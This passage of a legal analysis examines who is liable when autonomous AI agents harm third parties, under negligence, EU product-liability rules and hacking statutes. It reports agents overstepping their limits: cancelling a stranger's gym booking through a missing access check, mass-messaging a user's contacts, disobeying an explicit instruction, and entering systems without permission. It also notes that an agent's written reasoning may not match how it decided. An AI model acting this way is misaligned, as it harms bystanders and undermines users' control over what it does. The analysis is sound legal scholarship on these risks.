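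Lawyers can describe the same harm broadly, as "financial loss", which covers nearly everything a personal agent might do wrong, or narrowly, as "loss through an unchecked cancellation command", which covers almost nothing. Abungu expects claimants to argue for the broad description and companies for the narrow one. The UK taskforce's wording leaves room for this dispute. The taskforce, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That refers to kinds of act, whereas *Hughes* was about kinds of harm. Read literally, it would help a defendant who could foresee that someone might lose a booking but not that the agent would exploit a security flaw. Defendants' lawyers will quote the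 sentence, although the taskforce probably didn't mean to narrow the older rule.

The kind of harm in the gym case was easier to foresee than it looks. Bird asked about moving up a waitlist, which is possible only if someone ahead leaves or drops back. A user who thought briefly about the request could have seen that another member might lose out. Harm from the early bookings was harder to foresee, because a request for a place in a class doesn't suggest that anyone will be pushed aside.

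Some members of the Singapore group went further and argued that, because everyone knows agents act unpredictably, anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen even harms that would otherwise count as unforeseeable. Every possible harm would then meet the foreseeability requirement, so the requirement would no longer limit liability. The paper concedes that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm.

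Abungu's version is more careful. In some American states, courts decide whether the harm was foreseeable when they consider duty, before looking closely at the defendant's conduct. Abungu wants them to accept at that stage that agents can foreseeably cause injury through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their makers didn't intend), and to leave the detailed facts for breach and causation. Abungu argues persuasively that developers chose to build systems that perform well but are hard to predict, so they shouldn't escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. But the proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help the gym member.

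### What warnings and news reports change

The common law has long dealt with unpredictable things that people keep for their own benefit, such as animals. The owner of a dog that has always been gentle often isn't liable for its first bite, but may be liable for the next one because the owner then knows it may bite. Solicitors Journal mentions a similar comparison between AI agents and animals, which fits the iMessage incident well.

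Chris Boyd first used OpenClaw to email himself a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent about 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. The digests had given no sign that this would happen, but a reasonable person could foresee that a program with access to text messages might send some bad ones, and could have tested it on a single conversation first. Boyd told Bloomberg News, whose report The Star republished, that he later changed the code to reduce the risks. If he had instead restarted the agent with the same access and it had spammed his contacts again, he could hardly have argued that the harm was unforeseeable.

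Other people's incidents can also count as notice. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, the gym incident from April, the Singapore paper from May and the Australian Signals Directorate's advice from August. Bird had much less warning in April than someone who gives an agent the same task today. A company that builds agents now would find it hard to call a similar gym cancellation unforeseeable, since an official paper and worldwide news coverage have described almost the same thing.

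Users probably don't have to know everything that developers know. The Singapore group suggested judging users of a mass-market assistant by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", though more could be expected of experts. That user reads the news and the warning on the installation screen, but not a technical report on a model. OpenClaw is a harder case because its creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg News that it was meant for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". Someone who installs it despite such a warning can't easily plead ignorance, especially someone like Bird, who works for a company that sells AI.

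A warning can help a company by showing that it took some care and gave users a chance to protect others, but it can also hurt the company by proving that it knew about the risk. The displaced gym member never saw Anthropic's warning, so couldn't have acted on it. A warning protects strangers only if it changes what the user does, and a developer that expects users to ignore it may need to build in a safeguard.

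A company could also test its agent less to avoid learning things that would count against it. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI harms become foreseeable largely through the developer's own investigations, which developers currently have reasons not to undertake. It proposes tying responsibility to how each party acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies. Negligence law already partly counters the incentive to avoid testing, because courts also consider what the developer ought to have known. But the victim then has to prove what proper testing would have found, which may require experts and access to the model.

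### What reasonable care would have required

The Singapore group's approach to breach starts with what each party controls. The table applies it to the gym case.

| Party | What it controls | A precaution that might have worked | Its best defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The task, the accounts and the approvals | Telling the agent to ask before it changes anything for another member | The site should never have let one member cancel another's booking |
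| Deployer | The tools, the permissions and the approval features | Requiring approval for any cancellation the user didn't request | Software can't always tell whose booking a command will affect |
| Model developer | The training, the safety tests and the disclosures | Training the model to stop when it finds a missing access check | It tested the model, published the risk and couldn't remove it entirely |

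Bird was both user and deployer, so he had two sets of precautions available. The UK taskforce expects courts to judge the model developer mainly by industry practice and expert evidence. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

American judges have a more exact way to weigh precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless to leave out a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L (B < P × L).

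Suppose a personal agent sends 1,000 messages a month, and one message in 5,000 causes someone a $2,000 loss. (All figures here are invented.) The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/5,000 × $2,000, or $400 a month. Fifty of the messages go to strangers or mention money, and these account for most of the expected loss. Confirming a message takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time.

| Precaution | Cost per month | Expected loss averted | Expected loss remaining |
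| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confirmation | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| Confirm the 50 risky messages | $25 | $320 | $80 |
| Confirm all 1,000 messages | $500 | $380 | $20 |

A user is careless if they confirm none of the agent's messages, since $25 of effort would have averted $320 of expected loss. Confirming only the risky messages is enough, because confirming every message costs more than it saves.

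The comparison should be made separately for each added precaution. Even if confirming a message cost only 30 cents, it wouldn't be worth checking the other 950 messages as well as the 50 risky ones, because the extra checks would cost $285 and avert only $60 in losses. Comparing only the totals would obscure this, since checking all 1,000 would cost $300 and avert $380. At the original 50 cents, the extra checks would become worthwhile only if the average loss rose from $2,000 to about $16,000, as it might for an agent that handles property sales.

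The same calculation makes a stronger case for finding companies negligent. Suppose 10,000 people use such an agent, and the deployer could add a confirmation step for risky messages for $100,000. The step would take up $250,000 worth of users' time each month but avert $3.2 million in expected loss. Making it the default would protect every user's contacts, even if the user would never have thought of the precaution. The Singapore group similarly suggested light monitoring for routine tasks and human approval for significant ones, but gave no figures.

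In practice, nobody knows the probabilities this well, and English courts weigh the same considerations without doing the multiplication. The formula still helps show what the parties disagree about. If a user says that checking messages would defeat the purpose of having an agent, the reply is that nobody expected the user to check every message.

### Entrusting accounts and supervising the agent

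In American law, people can be liable for negligent entrustment if they hand something dangerous to a person they know is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in Bloomberg's report on Boyd, compares giving new AI agents access to a person's system with "giving a toddler a butcher knife". On that view, Boyd should have known that the agent he entrusted with his messages might misuse them.

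Strictly speaking, the doctrine of negligent entrustment doesn't fit, because it requires a human recipient and usually physical harm. But a court wouldn't need it, because giving software access to a message account is the user's own act, and the court can decide under ordinary negligence rules whether that act was careless.

Negligent entrustment fits better when somebody gives the agent to an unsuitable user. Suppose a man installs OpenClaw for his father, who has dementia, and connects it to the father's email and bank. The agent is the dangerous thing, the father is the person entrusted with it, and the son knows the risk. If the agent then physically harmed someone, the son would be in much the same position as an owner who lends a car to an unfit driver. A company that promoted an experimental agent to people it knew couldn't control it might face a similar argument.

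A careful choice of access may not be enough if nobody supervises the agent afterwards. The UK taskforce says that much will depend on how someone supervised an AI or should have supervised it. A user can set limits before going to bed, check the log in the morning and stop the agent once something goes wrong, but doesn't have to watch it all night. The Singapore group worried that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden on consumers, and it would also remove most of the reason to have an agent. If Boyd had watched the first 50 messages go out and done nothing, it would have been much easier to blame him for the other 450.

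### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The test seems fairly simple to apply to Bird's case. If his agent had needed his approval to cancel another member's booking, he would presumably have refused, since he told it to undo the cancellation as soon as he learned of it.

That assumes the agent would have obeyed. Alice gave her agent such an instruction and it went ahead anyway. The Singapore group pointed out that if an agent would have ignored a better instruction, the lack of one didn't cause the harm. A technical block is therefore stronger evidence than a written request. The group was also cautious about using an agent's written reasoning to establish why it acted, because that text doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

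Experiments may help show whether a missing safeguard contributed to the harm. A&O Shearman reports that the UK taskforce would accept simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Aikido's ten runs on a mock gym site are a small example. A claimant could run the same test hundreds of times, with and without the missing safeguard.

Suppose tests show, again with invented numbers, that an agent cancels a stranger's booking in 20 of 100 runs without a safeguard and in 12 of 100 with it. The safeguard prevents about 40% of cancellations, so any particular cancellation by an agent without it would probably have happened even with it. Because civil courts decide on what is more likely than not, the claimant must show, as a rough rule, that the missing safeguard would have cut the rate by more than half. This makes it harder to sue over a failure to make modest improvements in a model's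 training than over a missing approval step.

English courts can relax the ordinary test in some circumstances:

- If a defendant's breach of duty deprived the claimant of evidence, a court can view the claimant's remaining evidence generously. It did so in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer hadn't measured the noise its workers faced. A deployer that should have kept logs might face the same treatment.
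- If several careless parties together caused one harm, it can be enough that each made a material contribution. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI from this rule.
- In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where science couldn't identify which employer's asbestos had made a worker ill, it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it would be a stretch for a lost booking.

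None of the defendants can avoid liability just because the agent made the final decision. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. A California statute, AB 316, has a similar effect. An attacker who takes over the agent is a different kind of intervening cause, because the attacker is a responsible adult.

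### Losses that negligence often doesn't cover

A claimant who proves all of this may still recover nothing if the loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence, even though the harm was foreseeable. For such losses, English law generally requires that the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as when a bank vouches for a customer's credit. Bird assumed no responsibility towards the other people on the waitlist. Singapore is somewhat more open to these claims because its courts apply the same duty test to financial loss as to other kinds of damage. This may be why closeness mattered so much to the working group.

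It is no easier to recover damages for distress. English law compensates carelessly caused mental harm only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, and many American states also require the claimant to have been in physical danger. Murphy traces the courts' caution over psychiatric harm to an old fear of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An agent that can message everyone in an address book illustrates that fear well. Boyd's contacts were probably annoyed, and perhaps worried about him, but they almost certainly have no claim in negligence.

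The result can depend on luck, even when the agent's act and the user's carelessness are the same. If the gym's booking software had belonged to a clinic, the same command might have removed a patient from the waiting list for heart surgery. If the patient then died because of the delay, their family could sue for a physical injury, and the user's failure to require approval would matter a great deal.

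This also weakens the incentive that the Hand formula relies on. Under the formula, the user should spend $25 to save strangers $320. But if the strangers can't recover their losses, the user saves nothing by spending the $25, and the only reasons left to do it are conscience and reputation.

### When everyone was careful

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs adjustments for complex and opaque AI systems, but not an overhaul. Herbosch reasons from economics that good liability rules minimise the combined cost of precautions and injuries. They don't aim for zero injuries, because each further improvement in an AI system costs more and achieves less. Herbosch also argues that AI is less unusual than many lawyers suppose, because developers can generally predict the type of output, even though they may not predict a particular one, and courts already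 handle uncertain causation in medical cases. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the companies that build general-purpose models.

Negligence does not cover harm that occurs even though everyone has behaved properly. The Singapore group thought Alice's case might be an example. She gave sensible instructions, the companies might have tested their products and disclosed the risks, and the cloud company had industry-standard security. If so, nobody breached a duty, and the people whose identities were stolen would have no negligence claim against any of them.

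In the invented example, the user who confirms the 50 risky messages is careful by Hand's test but still leaves outsiders with an expected loss of $80 a month. If 100,000 people use agents in the same way, outsiders lose $8 million a month, and no one has to pay them. Careful users also have no financial reason to send fewer messages, because someone who sends ten times as many with the same care still owes nothing for imposing ten times the loss on others.

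Herbosch's defenders can reply that this is true of driving too, and that making careful people pay might discourage useful technology. That's a reasonable answer about how much harm society should accept, but a much less convincing one about who should bear it. Drivers and pedestrians often change places, and most people benefit from roads, but a person who has never used an AI agent can still lose a booking to someone who uses one. The user and the companies get most of the benefit, and they can spread the cost through prices or insurance more easily than a stranger can. This is the best argument for some form of liability without fault, although it doesn't settle which of them should pay.

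Herbosch is more convincing about the cases that arise now. In many of the known incidents, nobody had taken easy precautions, such as requiring approval before a cancellation or doing a trial run before giving an agent access to a whole address book. Negligence law can deal with that kind of carelessness if it compensates the type of loss involved.

As agents and their safeguards improve, more of the remaining harm may come from cases like Alice's. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. Medicine already has a simpler version of the problem. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a doctor who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The patient's claim against the doctor fails because the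 doctor wasn't negligent, so the patient has to consider suing the companies that developed or supplied the tool.

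## Product defect: when the maker pays without proof of carelessness

Product liability lets that patient, and anyone else injured by a defective product, claim compensation without proving carelessness. But as in negligence law, the maker generally doesn't have to pay for purely financial loss or embarrassment.

### Kinds of defect

American lawyers distinguish three kinds, which the American Law Institute set out in a 1998 Restatement.

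- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a thousand. The maker pays even if its quality control was excellent.
- A **design defect** affects every unit, because the design itself is unsafe. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.
- A **failure to warn** means that the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An example would be not telling users that an agent can send messages while they sleep.

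Most claims about agents will concern design, where liability is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. A court weighs the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent, much as courts weigh precautions under Judge Hand's formula. The claimant does not have to prove what the company's staff knew or did, but the maker owes nothing if its design was as safe as it reasonably could be.

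Claimants would therefore like to call a bad run a manufacturing defect, though it probably isn't one. In Aikido's test, the same agent cancelled a stranger's booking in two runs out of ten. Unlike two cracked bottles in a crate, those two runs used the same model and software as the other eight, and language models vary their output by design. The claimant's argument would be stronger if the developer had published rules for the model's behaviour, because the claimant could treat those rules as the intended design.

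People who never bought the product can bring these claims. Makers were once liable mainly to the people they sold to, but New York's highest court abandoned that limit for careless manufacture in *MacPherson v Buick* (1916). In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders after a defective car crossed the road and hit another. The court reasoned that bystanders, unlike buyers, can't inspect a car or choose a reputable make. The displaced gym member similarly had no say in which agent Andrew Bird used.

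### Product, service or speech

Strict liability applies to products. For services, such as accounting, the injured person generally has to prove negligence. American courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on a reference book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, and contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools.

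A personal agent is software that writes text, and a company may sell it by subscription, like a service.

The best-known ruling on AI software is *Garcia v Character Technologies*, from the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a Character A.I. chatbot, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, on 21 May 2025 the court refused to dismiss her design-defect claim and rejected the company's argument that software is not a tangible good. Mondaq explains that the court treated the app as a product only where the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. On free speech, Futurism quotes Judge Anne Conway as saying that the defendants "fail to articulate" why a language model's words are speech.

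The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but didn't find the app defective, and other courts don't have to follow it. Companies still dispute the point. In a motion to dismiss another suicide case, filed in San Jose on 15 May 2026, Google argued that chatbots' dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, as *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports. California's courts have also had to consider whether to coordinate several product-liability suits over ChatGPT, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Some legislators want to settle the question by statute, for example through the proposed AI LEAD Act.

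The distinction between design and expression works fairly well for agents. A claim about the gym would concern the agent's ability to cancel a booking without approval, which is part of its design, regardless of what the agent wrote to Bird. The distinction is harder to apply when an email itself causes the harm.

Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that judges who see AI as beneficial to society would hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Even if he is wrong, strict liability may make little difference in practice, because a design-defect claim involves much of the same weighing as a negligence claim.

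The type of loss may matter more than whether the agent counts as a product. Under the 1998 Restatement, a claimant can recover economic loss only if it results from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product. Someone who only lost money because of an agent would usually fail to recover it, even if the court considered the agent a product. It is unclear whether American courts would treat deleted files as damaged property for this purpose.

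### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law and resolves much of the argument over whether software is a product or a service. It treats software, expressly including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the owner's device or in the cloud. Information alone, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one for this purpose. An agent that first went on sale in early 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after such an update.

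A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive does not require proof that a safer alternative design existed, though such a design is useful evidence. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" would not by itself rule out a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

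Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Countries can restrict or exclude it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence would rarely help with overreach, because developers now test for it and describe it in their own publications.

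Liability for a defect falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand therefore counts as a manufacturer. If that company built another developer's defective model into its agent, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the victim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

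A private user who assembles an agent at home has a defence to this kind of claim if they have neither supplied the agent nor used it commercially. They need the defence because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use.

Makers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but a software maker can't if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It has that control as long as it can supply updates. It isn't responsible when the owner doesn't install one.

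### Evidence and presumptions

A friend whose files have disappeared can't inspect the agent's logs or the company's safety tests. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the company to present it in an understandable form.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes.

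Some claims will still be too technical to prove after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules may help victims more than the removal of fault does. But the Directive doesn't define "likely", so the outcome of hard cases is uncertain. If a missing safeguard would have prevented only 40% of harmful deletions, a claimant would probably fail under the ordinary English test, and it isn't obvious that the Directive would change the result.

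### Free software such as OpenClaw

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply by a non-profit organisation normally falls within this exemption, unless the organisation charges a price or takes personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. OpenClaw's volunteers, and a foundation that gave the program away, would therefore probably not be liable under the Directive.

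The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds OpenClaw into an assistant and sells it. That company is liable for defects in the free code. Giving software away doesn't always exempt it, either. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a business's own website, though this is the personal view of an Austrian app developer.

When a user installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to a paid model, the model is itself a product, so a victim could still sue its developer. But the victim would have to show a defect in the model, and the developer would blame the surrounding software, whose makers are exempt. If the model were also non-commercial and open-source, the victim might have no one to sue under the Directive. This is awkward because home-made agents often have the broadest access and the fewest built-in limits.

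### Losses the Directive covers

Only human beings can claim, so the gym and the company behind its booking software could not. The covered losses are narrow.

| What the victim suffers | Does the Directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Damaged property | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data were used for work, even partly |
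| A data leak | No, not by itself |
| A lost booking | No, not by itself |
| Financial loss without any covered injury or damage | No |

The Directive explicitly excludes pure economic loss and privacy infringements. If an agent misleads a seller about a buyer's income, the seller therefore can't claim the price of the goods under it. National legislators can't add such losses to the Directive's scheme, since it sets both a minimum and a maximum. Victims can still bring claims under other laws, such as a claim for compensation under data-protection law after a leak.

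The new rules' broadest improvement is for deleted data, which the 1985 law did not expressly cover. That law also excluded small property claims. Januschewsky notes that the new rules also drop the old €500 deduction for property damage.

### How far countries have got

The EU directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

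Germany has since adopted its law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament voted on 8 October and that the new rules apply from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

Delay matters to victims because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country implements the Directive, they have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

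Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether that term includes software sold on its own.

### Deleted photographs, a leaked diagnosis and the gym

Suppose that a company sells a personal agent in Germany in 2027, and that the agent harms three people who have never used it.

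A user asks the agent to free up cloud storage, and it permanently deletes a photo album that a friend had shared. A safer design would move files to a recoverable bin and ask before deleting anything another person uploaded. Both steps would cost the maker little, and many storage services already keep deleted files for a while. The friend has a good claim under the Directive because the agent destroyed private data.

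The claim may not be worth much. A friend with a free backup has suffered no financial loss. If a specialist can recover the files, the friend can claim the specialist's fee. The market value of photographs that cannot be recovered is probably close to zero, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. A friend who also used the photographs to advertise a business would get nothing under the Directive.

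**Diagnosis.** The user asks the agent to tell twelve dinner guests that a friend can't come. It finds the friend's email about a cancer diagnosis and includes the details. A safer design would hold back any message that passes on health information from someone else's email until the user approves it. This filter would miss some messages and stop some harmless ones, so the company could dispute how much it would have helped. A simpler design would show the user every group email before sending it.

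The leak itself is not a covered loss, however private the information was. If it caused depression that a doctor diagnosed and that needed treatment, the friend could claim against the maker for personal injury, including wages lost through the illness. Wages lost because an employer read the email and withdrew a job offer would be pure economic loss, which is not covered.

A gym member's agent cancels another member's reservation to move its user up the waitlist. A safer design would require approval for any command that changes another person's booking, and would stop the agent when it found that the server wasn't checking who owned a reservation.

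The member would still lose the case, because a place in a class is neither health nor property, and any lost money would be pure economic loss. The member also couldn't recover for the reservation as data the agent destroyed, because the gym used that record to run its business and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Suing the maker of the booking software would fail for the same reasons, even if the missing check made that software defective too.

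## Authorisation and intent: agents that enter other people's systems

Computer-misuse law protects computers and data even when nobody is injured, so it seems to fit the gym case better than negligence or product liability. But its main offences require a person who meant to access a system without permission, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks in on its own initiative.

### What hacking laws punish

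The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. Prosecutors enforce it, but victims can also sue. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, lists what a private claimant must prove under its provision on taking information:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
- the defendant had no authorisation, or exceeded it
- the defendant obtained information by doing so
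- the computer was a "protected" one, which in practice includes almost any machine connected to the internet
- the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

A business can quickly reach the $5,000 loss threshold by counting the hours its staff spend on the problem, but someone who lost a place in a gym class probably can't. Congress added the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who enter someone else's files by mistake or through carelessness.

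Australia's federal Criminal Code, which applies where the gym case happened, is more explicit about the state of mind required. Section 478.1 makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, which is data behind an access control such as a password. The person must intend the access or change and know that it is unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to any computer data and carries up to ten years in prison. It requires only recklessness about whether the change will do damage, but the person must still know that the change is unauthorised. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

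A user who carelessly gives an agent access to everything on a laptop therefore commits none of these offences just by being careless.

### Two kinds of permission

A user can allow an agent to use their account, but only the system's owner can decide what the account may be used for. Similarly, a tenant can lend a friend the key to their own flat but can't let the friend into the flat next door.

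| What the agent does | Did the user allow it? | Does the owner allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books a class during the normal booking window | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the user's own Friday class without being asked | No | Yes |
| Shops, as instructed, on a site that has banned agents | Yes | No, but the user may |
| Cancels a stranger's booking without being asked | No | No |

If an agent cancels its user's own class, that is a matter between the user and the agent's suppliers. Hacking law becomes relevant when an agent enters a system without the owner's permission.

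It isn't always clear what a system's owner has permitted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information even though his purpose was improper. Australia's Code has a similar rule on ulterior purposes. The Court didn't decide whether a ban in a website's terms makes access unauthorised, or whether the owner needs a technical barrier. That question matters for agents because many websites could ban them in their terms.

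### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on a consumer's agent concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon from the customer's own account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

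Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and told the company again afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send the label that would have identified the Assistant as an agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

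Perplexity argued that the customer was the one doing the shopping. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. It said that any intent was the customer's, because software has none, and that Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. Amazon replied that the Assistant, unlike Safari, navigates the store autonomously, and that Perplexity is responsible for those actions because its servers direct them.

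Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. It sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court called the dispute close. On 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win whether or not its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Mondaq. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions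 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy recalls having called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August. Judge Smith reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant is only a tool, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon. On his reasoning, Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's servers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in. The CDAFA claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers causing someone else's computer to be accessed.

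The appeals court decided who accessed Amazon but not whose permission counts. Judge Chesney's view that customers can't admit an agent over Amazon's objection may still be right. The court also left open tort claims and cases in which a company controls its agent so closely that the company itself enters the system. Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service, and a customer who ignores the ban could face a contract claim.

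Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon could still win if it can prove that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the judges believed, because the August ruling only predicted that Amazon would probably lose on the evidence so far.

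Congress could instead settle whether agents have permission to enter a platform. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require certain platforms to admit registered agents "on the same terms as a user", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The bill wouldn't settle who pays when an agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

### When nobody meant to break in

The Ninth Circuit's approach works well for ordinary shopping, where the customer wants the agent to be on the site, but less well when an agent does something that neither the user nor the system's owner allowed. If the agent is a tool and the user is the person accessing the system, a court has to ask what the user intended, even though the user may not have known what the agent was doing.

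The model developer usually knows even less about the particular intrusion, though it may know that such intrusions happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks into a system once in every 100,000 tasks and its users give it ten million tasks a month. The developer can expect about 100 intrusions a month. American tort law sometimes treats people as intending a result they are substantially certain to cause, but the American Law Institute would limit that rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group. Without that limit, a kitchen knife maker would be treated as intending its customers' cuts, since it knows some of them will cut themselves. The developer may well be careless, but carelessness isn't enough for liability under these hacking laws.

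Some users do have the necessary intent. A user who writes "get me in, I don't care whether it's allowed" has come close to ordering a break-in. American courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person is deliberately ignorant of a fact only if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to read the agent's log wouldn't meet that test, but switching off the log after the agent reported one break-in might.

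University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His remark is a fair description of offences that require intent, but it is too broad for civil law as a whole, because a careless user or company could still owe damages for negligence. California's AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but a claimant using a hacking statute still has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

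### Enjoying the benefit afterwards

Suppose an agent breaks into a theatre's booking system to get its user a seat at a sold-out play. The user finds out the next morning and goes to the play anyway.

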